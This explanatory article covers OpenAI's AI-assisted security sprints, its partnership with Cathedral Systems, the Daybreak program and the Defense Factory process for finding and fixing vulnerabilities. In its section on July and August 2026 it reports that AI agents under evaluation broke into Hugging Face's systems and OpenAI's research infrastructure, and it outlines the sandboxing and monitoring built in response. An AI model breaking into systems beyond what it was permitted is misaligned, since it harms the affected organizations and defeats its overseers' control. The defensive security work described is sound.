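# OpenAI's AI-powered internal security sprints

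## How companies test their own security, and why OpenAI sped up in 2026

In a security sprint, many of a company's staff briefly stop other work to find and fix security weaknesses. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was planning its next sprint. Its teams will use the company's own AI models to test and strengthen its systems, and researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems will join them.

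### Basic terms

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop, opens invoice 1041, changes the number in the web address to 1042 and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. The server checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, configuration or permissions that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability to cause harm or gain access. In this case, the exploit could be just a few lines of code that count upward from invoice 1 and save every page.

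A tester's report of the flaw is called a finding, even before anyone has confirmed it. A finding that turns out to be wrong is a false positive. Suppose the tester also reports the page for delivery addresses because its code lacks the same check. An engineer tries the trick there and gets an error, because another program in front of the page already turns away the wrong customers. Triage means sorting findings by severity, removing duplicates and deciding what to fix first. If five people report the invoice flaw, their reports become one job, which comes before less serious ones such as an outdated component on a page that only staff can open.

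Triage has become more important as findings have become easier to produce. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled asking the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to check a simple personal website. In about 15 minutes it listed 13 issues, many of which Brockman thought were probably not exploitable on their own. The model then spent about an hour fixing the site. A company with thousands of programs could easily end up with more findings than its engineers can check, and Brockman calls producing more findings for people to validate an "anti-goal".

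### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and bounties

Companies have four established ways of looking for such flaws. The boundaries vary in practice, but the usual arrangement is this:

| Method | Who does it | What access they have | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Software that the company's engineers set up | Source code, running services or both | It has no end; it runs on a schedule or at every code change |
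| Penetration test | Usually a hired firm | A defined set of systems, often with test accounts | On an agreed date, with a report |
| Red-teaming | People or AI agents acting as attackers | Often very little at first; they have to gain the rest | When they reach their goal or run out of time |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers, for a reward | Usually what any customer or visitor has | It has no fixed end; the offer stands until the company withdraws it |

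A traditional scanner is good at finding known patterns, such as a password left in the code, but it would probably miss the invoice flaw because the page runs without errors and the scanner has no record of which customer owns which invoice. A penetration tester with two test accounts would likely try the trick early on. A red team might pass over the flaw unless it led toward the team's goal, such as the customer database. The exercise would also show whether the company's security staff noticed the intrusion. A bounty hunter might report the flaw within a day or years later. The company pays bounty hunters only for valid reports, but it cannot choose where they look.

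An AI agent can read the invoice page's code, work out who should see what, and then try the attack, so a routine scan begins to resemble a small penetration test. Brockman recommends having agents review code changes before they go into the product, and looking specifically for ways around access controls, such as the invoice flaw.

A sprint differs from all four methods mainly in who does the repairs. A penetration tester hands over a report, and the engineers who own the code fix the problems around their other work. During a sprint, those engineers set their other work aside. They also have insiders' access and knowledge, so they don't need to spend days breaking in. Like a penetration test, a sprint has a time limit, but it can cover much more of the company, and the staff can use scanners, red teams or any other method along the way.

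A sprint has its own weaknesses. It slows or stops product work. The people who wrote a system may miss a flaw because they still hold the assumptions that caused it, so it helps to invite outsiders. The results also become outdated as engineers keep changing the code. OpenAI therefore also has a continuous, largely automated process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which it calls the Defense Factory.

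### What an AI lab has to protect

Some of what an AI lab guards is the same as at any software company, and some is not:

- User data, which at a chatbot company includes private conversations and uploaded files.
- Source code, both for the products and for training the models. A thief can learn the company's methods from it and can also search it for further flaws.
- Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the company's filters, and the company has no way to take it back.
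- Credentials, meaning passwords, access keys and similar secrets. An intruder with a valid key can look like an employee.
- The computers used for research, where the lab trains and tests its models.

How a company arranges these assets determines whether they protect or expose one another. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) relayed the news agency Reuters' account of concerns that OpenAI staff raised before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Reuters' sources said that employees with access to the company's code could view technical details of projects other than their own, and that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments for testing models. OpenAI replied that it restricted access to sensitive work, that its main code repository did not hold all of its code or model weights, and that its internal tools now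 get regular reviews.

The research computers are unusual because they run a lot of code written by AI models, often code that no person has read. A lab therefore has to protect them from both outside intruders and the models working on them.

### July and August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, and Brockman later wrote that the agents had also penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In Brockman's words, the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

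Within weeks, OpenAI had a second reason to worry. On August 7 it said that Astra, then an unreleased model, might meet the threshold for Critical, a more serious cybersecurity rating than the High given to GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which describes how the company tracks dangerous capabilities and prepares for them. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

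OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the fullest account of what stopped and for how long. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, which OpenAI used to harden and red-team its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

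The new rules for those environments are based on the assumption that some defenses will fail. Model-written code must run in a stronger sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to anything outside it. OpenAI designed the network controls so that a single break-in is not enough to reach the internet or the company's other networks. It was also investing in automated tests in which its own models simulate attacks on these boundaries.

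OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Detectors watch a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. That is a lot of computing power for a safeguard, which suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously. But OpenAI is the only source for these measures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, drew on the same disclosure.

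OpenAI began urging every other organization to hurry as well because, Brockman argues, defenders have a few months in which their tools are better than those of most attackers. This is the "window" in his essay's title. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had begun limiting its hacking-capable models to defenders it trusted. Meanwhile, other companies released open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run or modify them, with hacking abilities that Brockman estimated were only a few months behind the best. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't recall it the way it could refuse a suspicious customer.

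Brockman also argues that AI may eventually favor defense. Models could learn to write much more secure code, and they could produce mathematical proofs that programs behave as intended. Both would mostly help with new software. Flaws in old systems remain until someone finds and repairs them, and an attacker may need only one that the defenders missed. That makes a concentrated search attractive now, whatever the long-run balance. However, Brockman gives no measurement of the gap between open and restricted models, and OpenAI sells the tools that the essay recommends, though the essay does mention that competitors exist.

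### Daybreak

While OpenAI worked on its own defenses, it also gave other organizations wider access to its security models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that the program for this, Daybreak, launched in May 2026. Daybreak addresses the problem that a defender's request often looks just like an attacker's. Someone who wants to know whether the invoice flaw is real has to ask how to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models from several companies had often refused many defenders' requests.

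Filters outside the model block requests that look like hacking, and the model itself may also refuse. On August 10, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers that deal with these two kinds of refusal separately, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work and that refuse much less. It is for authorized vulnerability research, for confirming that an exploit works and for security testing.

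OpenAI measured how often the models in each tier complied with a set of advanced requests, such as finding ways around a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so Blue makes almost no difference for requests of this kind. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model introduced that day, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. The test measures willingness to comply, not skill. In another of OpenAI's internal tests, on finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below ordinary Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

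Individuals and organizations that do authorized security work may apply. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, restricts what they may use the models for and asks for legal attestations. Since September 1 it has also required individual account holders to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Red needs a separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI promised Blue at half the commercial price to every verified US government body, while Red remains full price and available on request.

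By September 3, thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That day, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, and it wanted recipients to use the subsidized access within six months. The United States comes first, with priority for operators of essential services such as water systems and electric grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers. Many of them look after old systems with few staff and little money.

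The $1 billion is credit toward OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. A water utility that uses the credit to find 200 flaws still needs people to judge the findings and install the fixes without shutting off the water. OpenAI acknowledged part of this difficulty by adding training and hands-on help, including a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports the cyber defenses of thousands of American public-sector organizations. Applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. The form asks applicants to leave out any vulnerabilities they know of, which is sensible because a collection of unfixed flaws would be worth stealing.

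On November 5, three days after announcing the sprint, OpenAI introduced a newer security model and again directed applicants to Daybreak. For a product announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* puts unusual emphasis on the model's training to stay within the scope that researchers set.

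## What OpenAI announced in November 2026

In a short announcement on November 2, OpenAI said that "new researchers and security partners" would join its own teams for its "next internal security sprint". The plural "partners" suggests that several outside groups may take part, but OpenAI named only Cathedral Systems, a start-up that four former US government employees launched in 2026.

### The work that Cathedral will do

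Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using its models, to "challenge" OpenAI's defenses. OpenAI expects them to bring expertise and ways of finding weaknesses that differ from its own. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's co-founder and chief executive, said in a statement in the same post that the two companies will look for weaknesses, test fixes and strengthen OpenAI's approach to "continuous defense".

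Testing fixes may turn out to be the most useful item on that list. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example adds the missing check to its invoice page. The engineer tries the old trick, gets an error and closes the job. But the trick still works on the link for downloading each invoice as a PDF, which runs on different code. An engineer who thinks of the flaw as a problem with one page can easily miss this, while an attacker will look for any way to get other people's invoices.

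OpenAI's Defense Factory already retests each fix independently after engineers install it, according to the company's *The defender's window is closing*. Cathedral would add a check by people from outside the company. Those people will use OpenAI's models too, so they may miss any kind of flaw the models tend to overlook. However, they can choose where to point the models, what to ask for and which odd results to pursue, which could still matter a lot. For example, an agent that reviews the code of a login page may never check whether a former contractor's access key still works.

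Neither company said that Cathedral writes fixes. On its page about *Daybreak*, OpenAI divides defensive work into six steps: "inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate, and prove". The last step means showing that the repair works. Kliger's statement covers discovery and proof, and probably validation. OpenAI's engineers presumably make the repairs, since they know the code and will have to maintain it.

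It is also unclear what working "alongside" OpenAI's teams will mean. If engineers explain their systems to Cathedral's researchers, the researchers will probably find more flaws in the same time. The exercise becomes closer to red-teaming if the researchers attack without warning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reported that AI systems at OpenAI triage almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them. A surprise attack would test whether those systems ever dismiss a real intrusion as harmless.

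The rest of the announcement mostly covered other security work. OpenAI said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in the previous sprint and mentioned its larger bug bounties, which can now reach $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also repeated September's promise of subsidies for defenders, according to a Chinese news brief from TMTPost, *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作*.

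### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI had not announced a start date when EconoTimes covered the sprint on November 3. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have announced one or published any results. Perhaps the two companies had not settled on a date. Keeping the date secret also makes sense, because a company's own people set off many alarms during a sprint, and an intruder who knew the date could go unnoticed among them.

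The length is unknown too, as Schock (2026) noted in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*. Agents may need only a few days to search a lot of code for common mistakes. Working out how several minor flaws combine into a serious one takes longer, and repairing a system that many others depend on takes longer still. But if a quarter of the product engineers stop their usual work for two weeks, the company loses as much product work as if all of them had stopped for two and a half days. EconoTimes reports that, according to Reuters' sources, added security controls could take engineering time, slow work and complicate plans to sell shares to the public. A sprint creates some of the same pressure, and OpenAI has not said whether the next one will involve as many engineers as the last.

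OpenAI wrote about strengthening "our systems" and protecting "our platforms" but did not say which ones. The platforms could be ChatGPT and the services that developers pay for, and the systems could include the research computers, which, according to Brockman, the agents broke into in July. If Cathedral tests only the products, the results will reveal little about the security of those computers.

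Neither OpenAI's description of the partnership nor the press coverage gives the following details either:

- **Access to the systems.** Cathedral might start with an ordinary customer account, or it might get source code, an employee's login or a connection to the internal network. Each step makes flaws easier to find and a leak more damaging.
- **Access to the models.** Going by OpenAI's August test, researchers with only an ordinary model would run into refusals all the time, while those with a Daybreak Red model rarely would. OpenAI has not said which models Cathedral will use, or whether they include unreleased ones.
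- **Payment.** OpenAI might pay a fixed fee or a price per finding, or Cathedral might work in return for model access and publicity. A price per finding encourages researchers to report many small flaws. Under a fixed fee, they can afford to spend a week on one difficult attack that may fail.
- **Publication.** OpenAI published some figures about the previous sprint, but it has made no such promise for this one.

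If OpenAI does publish results, the most useful figure would be the number of serious, confirmed vulnerabilities that Cathedral found and OpenAI's staff and automated searches had missed. The total number of findings will not show whether Cathedral helped. OpenAI could publish the narrower figure without describing any unfixed flaw.

### Cathedral's founders, money and plans

Most public information about Cathedral comes from one news report. *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation*, which Jeans wrote for Reuters in July 2026, relies on three unnamed sources. Cathedral declined to comment and does not appear to have a public website.

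Its founders are Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein. All four worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation led by Elon Musk. More than 250,000 people left the federal workforce during DOGE's campaign in 2025. Kliger then became chief data officer at the Pentagon and was involved in its legal fight with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, over how the military would use Anthropic's AI. Farritor, a former SpaceX intern, oversaw cost cutting at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Elez, who had also worked at SpaceX, went to the Treasury Department for DOGE.

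The company's plans seem to have grown, or at least become better known, within a few months. *Ex-DOGE Engineers Raise $130 Million for AI Security Startup* (MacColl and Varnham O'Regan, 2026) described three founders, not including Elez, who were raising $130 million to secure government systems against national security threats. By the time of Jeans' report, Cathedral had closed a $160 million round at a $1.4 billion valuation. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the round, and both took board seats.

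Two of Jeans' sources said that Cathedral wanted US government contracts for AI-powered cyber operations, both defensive and offensive, against adversaries such as China. Defensive work would include finding and closing flaws in government networks. Offensive work means breaking into an adversary's systems, for example to spy or disable something. Cathedral was also looking to buy a data center or reserve computing power with a partner. Defence Connect reported in *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new cyber start-up Cathedral to bolster US military operations* that this would be for classified work, and that the company had not announced exactly how it would achieve its aims.

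Investors were funding similar firms at the time. In June, a start-up called Twenty raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, told Axios that it was founded "to industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026). Axios considered it rare for a company to advertise offensive tools so openly. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to handle vulnerability reports. TNW saw this as a sign that the administration considers AI cyber defense a priority (*Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*, 2026).

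The OpenAI sprint is therefore an unusual job for Cathedral. The customer is a private company, the work is defensive, and OpenAI announced it publicly. The announcement is valuable publicity for a firm that has shown little of what it can do. Kliger's statement reads partly as an advertisement for both companies. In it, Kliger praises OpenAI for "setting an important example" and urges every company to consider doing the same. Cathedral could sell those companies its help, and OpenAI already sells the models.

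### Reasons to bring in such a partner

OpenAI's stated reason is that Cathedral has different expertise and a different approach. July's breach illustrates why that can help. According to Help Net Security, the weaknesses involved included credentials that had leaked online and previously unknown vulnerabilities. Even a careful review of a program will not reveal that somebody posted a password for it on a public website, but an outside attacker might start by searching for leaked passwords.

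Cathedral's military ambitions may be an advantage here. An AI lab has to expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal its model weights or research. A firm that intends to break into the systems of countries such as China needs people who can get past professional defenders, and they could test OpenAI more realistically than a routine check of its websites would. They might be patient enough to combine a stolen credential, a carelessly granted permission and a small software flaw into one attack, as a spy agency would.

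This argument depends on whom Cathedral has hired, which the company has not said. The founders' jobs that Jeans describes were mostly in data, engineering and cost cutting, and are little evidence of skill at breaking into computers. The researchers who work on the sprint may well be other people with long careers in security, but outsiders have no published research, customer list or competition results by which to judge them.

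OpenAI also had more established firms to choose from. More than 120 organizations signed its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories include Trail of Bits and SpecterOps, which have tested other companies' security for years, but not Cathedral. A new company has many reasons not to sign a letter, so this isn't evidence against Cathedral, but OpenAI has not explained why it chose the firm for the sprint. OpenAI may have other firms lined up and have announced Cathedral first.

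### Reasons for caution

The published doubts about Cathedral date from the summer, before the partnership, and concern the company in general. TNW pointed out that Cathedral had disclosed neither revenue nor contracts, and argued that its valuation reflected the team's government relationships rather than anything its product had done. These doubts matter to OpenAI mainly because Cathedral's researchers might turn out to be mediocre. OpenAI would then lose some time, and it may also feel safer than it should if their attack fails because they lack skill.

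Jeans said that Cathedral's ties to the Trump administration could become a burden if the administration changes, and that a Democratic Congress might scrutinize its government contracts. This political risk is minor for a single sprint but would grow if the partnership became permanent.

Jeans also reported that a judge was concerned about Elez's work at the Treasury because Elez had accessed highly sensitive material. Elez later left DOGE after the *Wall Street Journal* reported racist posts on a social media account, and returned after President Trump and Vice President Vance called for it. Nothing public indicates whether Elez will take part in OpenAI's sprint. Still, a company that lets outsiders into its systems would normally check how they have handled sensitive access before.

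The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that lists Cathedral as a potential hazard because AI for military cyber operations carries risks to security, infrastructure and international stability. The entry, *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026), deserves little weight because it records no harm, an AI wrote its summary, and the OECD does not present such entries as its official view.

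The announcement and Jeans' report together raise a more specific concern, which nobody seems to have discussed in public. A young company that wants to sell offensive cyber operations to a government will learn where one of the world's leading AI labs is weak. Companies routinely hire penetration testers even though the testers learn their secrets. But an ordinary testing firm has little use for a client's flaws after reporting them, while a firm in the offensive business might.

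How useful it is to know about a flaw depends on the flaw. If Cathedral finds a mistake in a program that only OpenAI runs, knowing about it is almost useless once OpenAI repairs it. Knowledge of how OpenAI arranges its networks, or of which behavior its monitoring ignores, stays useful for longer because a company can't rebuild those things in a week.

The hardest case is a flaw in software that OpenAI shares with thousands of other organizations, such as an operating system or a password manager. OpenAI would want the software's maker to fix it for everyone. An offensive operation could use the same flaw against a target that runs the software, and the flaw is most valuable while nobody else knows about it. Cathedral's researchers could find such a flaw using OpenAI's models on OpenAI's systems, and have a commercial reason to keep it secret. There is no sign that Cathedral would do this,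 and the sprint's contract may well forbid it.

A contract could deal with most of these problems. OpenAI could require Cathedral to work only on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can record what the researchers do, and to report every flaw in shared software to the maker within a fixed time. It could also bar the people on the sprint from offensive projects for some months afterward. These conditions would be a burden for Cathedral, especially if it wants its best researchers for government work. Neither company has said whether the agreement contains any of them.

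## How the previous sprint worked, by OpenAI's account

For its previous sprint, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and brought together staff from its security, research and product teams. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the core products and platform, told them the work took priority over everything except critical business operations. They used the company's latest cybersecurity models to search hundreds of systems. The Defense Factory grew out of that effort.

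Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from one web page, OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, published in September 2026. It is partly a report on the sprint and partly advice to other companies, and it is sometimes hard to tell which is which. OpenAI labels a few steps "proposed", for example, so it may not have used them in the sprint. It also promised a technical post, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. However, OpenAI has published guides to its security products and many of the written instructions that its agents follow, and these fill in a lot of the detail. The versions that OpenAI uses internally may differ. (OpenAI also offers customers a product called Daybreak Defense Factory, which runs scans and prepares patches remotely.)

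The process has five stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Cloud records, code, deployment settings, data on who owns what | A list linking systems to their code and owners | How often agents refresh the list and whether they may change it |
| Discovery | The inventory, source code, a threat model, a security policy | A pool of suspected vulnerabilities | What to scan and which threats matter |
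| Dynamic validation | The suspected vulnerabilities and an application that agents can run | Vulnerabilities with evidence that an attack works | Whether to open an issue for engineers |
| Ownership assignment | Validated vulnerabilities, ownership records, workplace chat, the issue tracker | An issue with a named owner | Who owns the unclear cases |
| Verified remediation | The issue, the evidence, instructions for working on that code | A fix that passes a test in the live product | Whether to accept the fix, install it and close the issue |

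OpenAI's page does not follow any single vulnerability through these stages, so this example is invented. Suppose a company's chat product shows a preview of any link a user pastes, and one of the company's servers fetches the linked page to make it. The server blocks links to internal addresses, because otherwise anyone could use it to read pages meant only for staff. But a user can paste a link to an outside website that redirects the server to an internal address. If the server checks only the first address, it will follow the redirect and may put an internal page in the preview.

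### Inventory

Agents start by comparing several incomplete records, because a company can't test a server that everybody has forgotten. Cloud records list the machines that are running, deployment settings list the software that should be on them, and ownership data lists the teams in charge. The agents match each address that accepts outside requests with the code behind it and an owner. OpenAI wants them to keep the evidence for each match and mark the gaps.

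In the invented case, the agents find the preview server in the cloud records and trace it to its code. The listed owner is a team that the company broke up last year. Guessing a new owner would cause trouble later, so the agents mark the owner as unknown. Disagreements between records can also be useful. For example, a machine that appears only in the cloud records may be one that nobody has updated for years.

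During the sprint, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped build the inventory while staff gathered existing findings into a shared backlog. The teams began repairing urgent problems before they had a complete list of systems or owners. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a slide deck for companies that want to do the same, also recommends a six-week plan in which some staff fix urgent risks at once while others build the inventory and the test environments. Starting repairs early makes sense because some of the known flaws were probably serious, and building an inventory doesn't fix them. The drawback is that the first repairs go to systems somebody was already watching.

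### Discovery

To search well, an agent needs a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want from a system and where the attacker could get in. For the preview server, the most important facts are that strangers choose the links and that the server can reach the internal network. An agent that didn't know this might treat the server as a harmless tool for making pictures. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises customers to edit the threat model when scans miss the areas they care about or turn up findings in unexpected places.

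Agents then scan the code and look for attack paths, or ways to get from one weakness to the next. OpenAI does not prescribe a fixed order. Reports from other sources skip the search and go into the pool of suspected vulnerabilities. In the invented case, the first suspicion arises when an agent reads the preview server's code and notices that it checks the address once and then calls a standard function that follows any forwarding.

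The next step was triage, in which Codex rated batches of findings against a rubric, a written list of criteria for each level of severity. According to OpenAI, the early labels were too broad, and the ratings changed with the instructions that agents received. One agent might have rated the preview flaw as urgent and another as routine because their instructions were worded differently. An engineer with a long queue would then have worked on the wrong findings.

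OpenAI began keeping numbered versions of the rubric and instructions so that staff could see which change had altered the ratings. It also recorded what priority its human reviewers expected for a finding and why, and added repeatable tests, which presumably compared the agents' ratings with the reviewers'. Staff continued to spot-check the results, which also helped them catch weak reports.

The other problem was duplicates, which turned out to be more than a third of all findings. OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until its agents had become better at recognizing duplicates. It tried the improved method on a small batch and had people review that batch before running the method repeatedly.

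Agents can also mistakenly merge reports of different flaws. Suppose another agent reports that the preview server accepts an internal address if the attacker writes it in an unusual format. This resembles the forwarding flaw but needs a different repair, so if an agent merges the two reports, engineers may close the issue while one flaw remains. OpenAI's tool for customers with a backlog avoids this risk by keeping a separate result for every finding, including apparent duplicates, according to OpenAI's *Triage a backlog*. OpenAI has not said how often its agents wrongly merged findings during the sprint.

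### Dynamic validation

An agent can learn a lot about a suspected vulnerability by tracing the code path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation and looking for checks along the way. OpenAI's backlog tool, which only reads code, gives each finding one of three verdicts: confirmed, not actionable or needs review. A finding needs review when the answer depends on something the code doesn't show, such as how or where the system runs, or what the company's policy allows.

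The preview server's code, for example, has a mistake, but a network rule might stop the server from reaching internal addresses, or the internal pages might require a login. Conversely, a setting in the live product may turn off a second check that looks solid in the code. This is why the Defense Factory includes dynamic validation, in which agents confirm a finding by reproducing it in a running copy of the system.

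To test the invented finding, an agent sets up a copy of the preview server, a fake outside website, and a fake internal page containing a made-up password. It then pastes a link to the website, which redirects the server to the internal page. If the password appears in the preview, the attack works, and the agent saves the request and the result as evidence.

OpenAI's public instructions for this stage favor tests that resemble a real attack. A copy of them, Tessl's *validation*, has agents first write up to five criteria for judging a finding, then pick the strongest realistic method, such as attacking through the interface a user would have or writing a small test of the suspect code. If they suspect that a certain file can crash a program, they try to make such a file. They must also base their confidence on the evidence, not on how dangerous the type of flaw sounds.

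#### When a test fails to run

Now suppose the preview comes back blank. The server may have refused to follow the forwarding, which would be good evidence that the finding is wrong. But the fake internal page may never have started because the test copy lacked software it needed. The server would then have had nothing to fetch, and the blank preview would not be evidence either way. An agent that confused the two cases would dismiss a real flaw as a false positive.

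OpenAI's public instructions therefore forbid agents from treating setup errors, failed builds or missing software as immediate evidence against a finding. Agents have to record what blocked the test and exactly what they still can't prove. It would also help to check, before the attack, that the server can preview an ordinary page and that the fake internal page opens when the agent visits it directly. If either check fails, the agent has to fix the test before it can learn anything about the flaw.

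OpenAI found that setting up test environments limited how many findings it could validate during the sprint. It started with selected services that it could run repeatedly, then worked through missing software and differences in configuration. The services that are hardest to copy are often old and connected to many other systems, and they might also be the most likely to contain a forgotten flaw. OpenAI has not said which services it left for later or whether it got to them.

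The Defense Factory counts a vulnerability as validated only if an agent has reproduced it. OpenAI's public instructions, however, let agents rely on reading the code alone when a test would need unavailable systems or too much setup. The stricter rule makes the label "validated" more trustworthy, but some real vulnerabilities never get it. OpenAI keeps disproven and inconclusive results on record with the finding so that someone can return to it.

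#### Environments that exist for one run

Each test environment contains the service being tested and the software, settings and neighboring services it needs to work. OpenAI automatically creates a new environment for every run and discards it afterward, along with any changes the agents made.

Otherwise, one test could spoil the next. For example, if one agent loosened a network rule to get the preview server running and another agent reused that copy, the forwarding attack might work only because of the loosened rule. The second agent would then report a vulnerability that doesn't exist in the live product. The environments are also isolated from other systems, which matters because the agents in them carry out working attacks.

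A copy can still differ from the live product without anyone noticing. If the copy has an outdated network rule, the test gives the wrong result even if it runs smoothly. Making a new copy each time doesn't help, because each one has the same mistake.

### Ownership assignment

Early in the sprint, staff had to find out for themselves which team should fix each flaw, and that can take a long time in a large company. OpenAI then put its information about services and owners into a form that agents could reuse. The agents labeled findings and sent them to teams in batches, and people took over when the owner was unclear.

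For the invented flaw, the ownership records still name the team that no longer exists. An agent searches the workplace chat and finds that two engineers from another team have been answering questions about link previews for months. It suggests their team as the owner, and because the records conflict, a member of the security staff checks with the engineers before assigning the issue. The issue includes the saved attack, so the engineers don't have to repeat the investigation.

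OpenAI warns that "assignment is not acknowledgment", because a team may not have read the message or may think the issue belongs to someone else. OpenAI therefore measured how many assignments the teams accepted, which is a better measure than how many the agents sent. Other companies can't copy this stage directly, because the agents' instructions depend on how a company keeps its records.

### Verified remediation

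Codex wrote all the patches (proposed code changes) in the sprint. In the process described in OpenAI's customer guide, *Fix and verify security findings*, the agent makes the smallest change that solves the problem and saves it separately from the code that engineers are working on. An engineer then reads every changed file and should reject broad rewrites, unrelated tidying and anything that weakens another protection. According to Tessl's *fix-finding*, a public copy of OpenAI's instructions, if the code is already safe and needs no patch, the agent must prove that it is safe.

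In the invented case, the agent changes the preview server so that it checks every address a website forwards it to. It also writes a regression test, an automatic check that warns engineers if the flaw comes back. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* recommends a test that fails before the fix and passes afterward. A test that passes both times might not be testing the flaw. When the agent can't safely create a reliable test, it has to record what remains unproven.

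Next, the agent repeats the original attack and tries some close variations. When it writes the internal address as one long number, the patched server still accepts it, so the agent has to improve the patch. It also checks that ordinary previews work, including those for shortened links, which rely on forwarding. Without this last check, the agent could block all forwarding to stop the attack and not notice that it had broken previews for shortened links.

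#### Merged but not deployed

After an engineer approves the patch, the company merges it into the main copy of the code. Closing the issue at this point would be premature, because the servers that customers use don't run the new code until the company deploys it, which may take days and can fail on some servers.

OpenAI's follow-up checks during the sprint revealed this gap between merged patches and fixes running on all its servers. After a small trial, OpenAI expanded the checks on deployed fixes, and the system began commenting on an issue when it confirmed the fix. OpenAI did not let the system reopen issues automatically, because it had not yet worked out how to allow for slow deployments. A fix that is still being deployed looks the same in a test as one that has failed. The caution seems reasonable, but until the system can do this, a person has to notice that a fix is missing and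 reopen the issue.

It is hard to tell how complete these checks are today. OpenAI lists independent retests of deployed fixes among the benefits of the Defense Factory, but where it describes the system in more detail, it calls the software that would do this a "proposed custom integration". Together with the account of the trial, this suggests that OpenAI retests some deployed fixes automatically and is still building the rest of the checks. OpenAI also cautions that its records can show a finding as done without anyone having independently verified a deployed fix.

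The invented finding ends with such a retest. The company puts a harmless page at an internal address and sends the forwarding link to each group of its live servers. Only one group fetches the page. Its update failed, so it is still running the previous week's code, and an attacker who happened to reach it could still have used the flaw. Engineers repeat the update. In the next retest, no group fetches the page, and an engineer closes the issue.

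### What agents keep from one run to the next

Since OpenAI discards each test environment, anything worth keeping has to be stored elsewhere. Some of it goes into skills, which are written instructions for a particular job. OpenAI has published separate skills for threat modeling, code scanning, triage, validation, tracking, patch writing and patch checking. If an investigator discovers that a broken test can cause blank previews, the team can add that to the validation skill for every agent that uses it. A mistake in a skill can reach all those agents too, so there is good reason to test changes.

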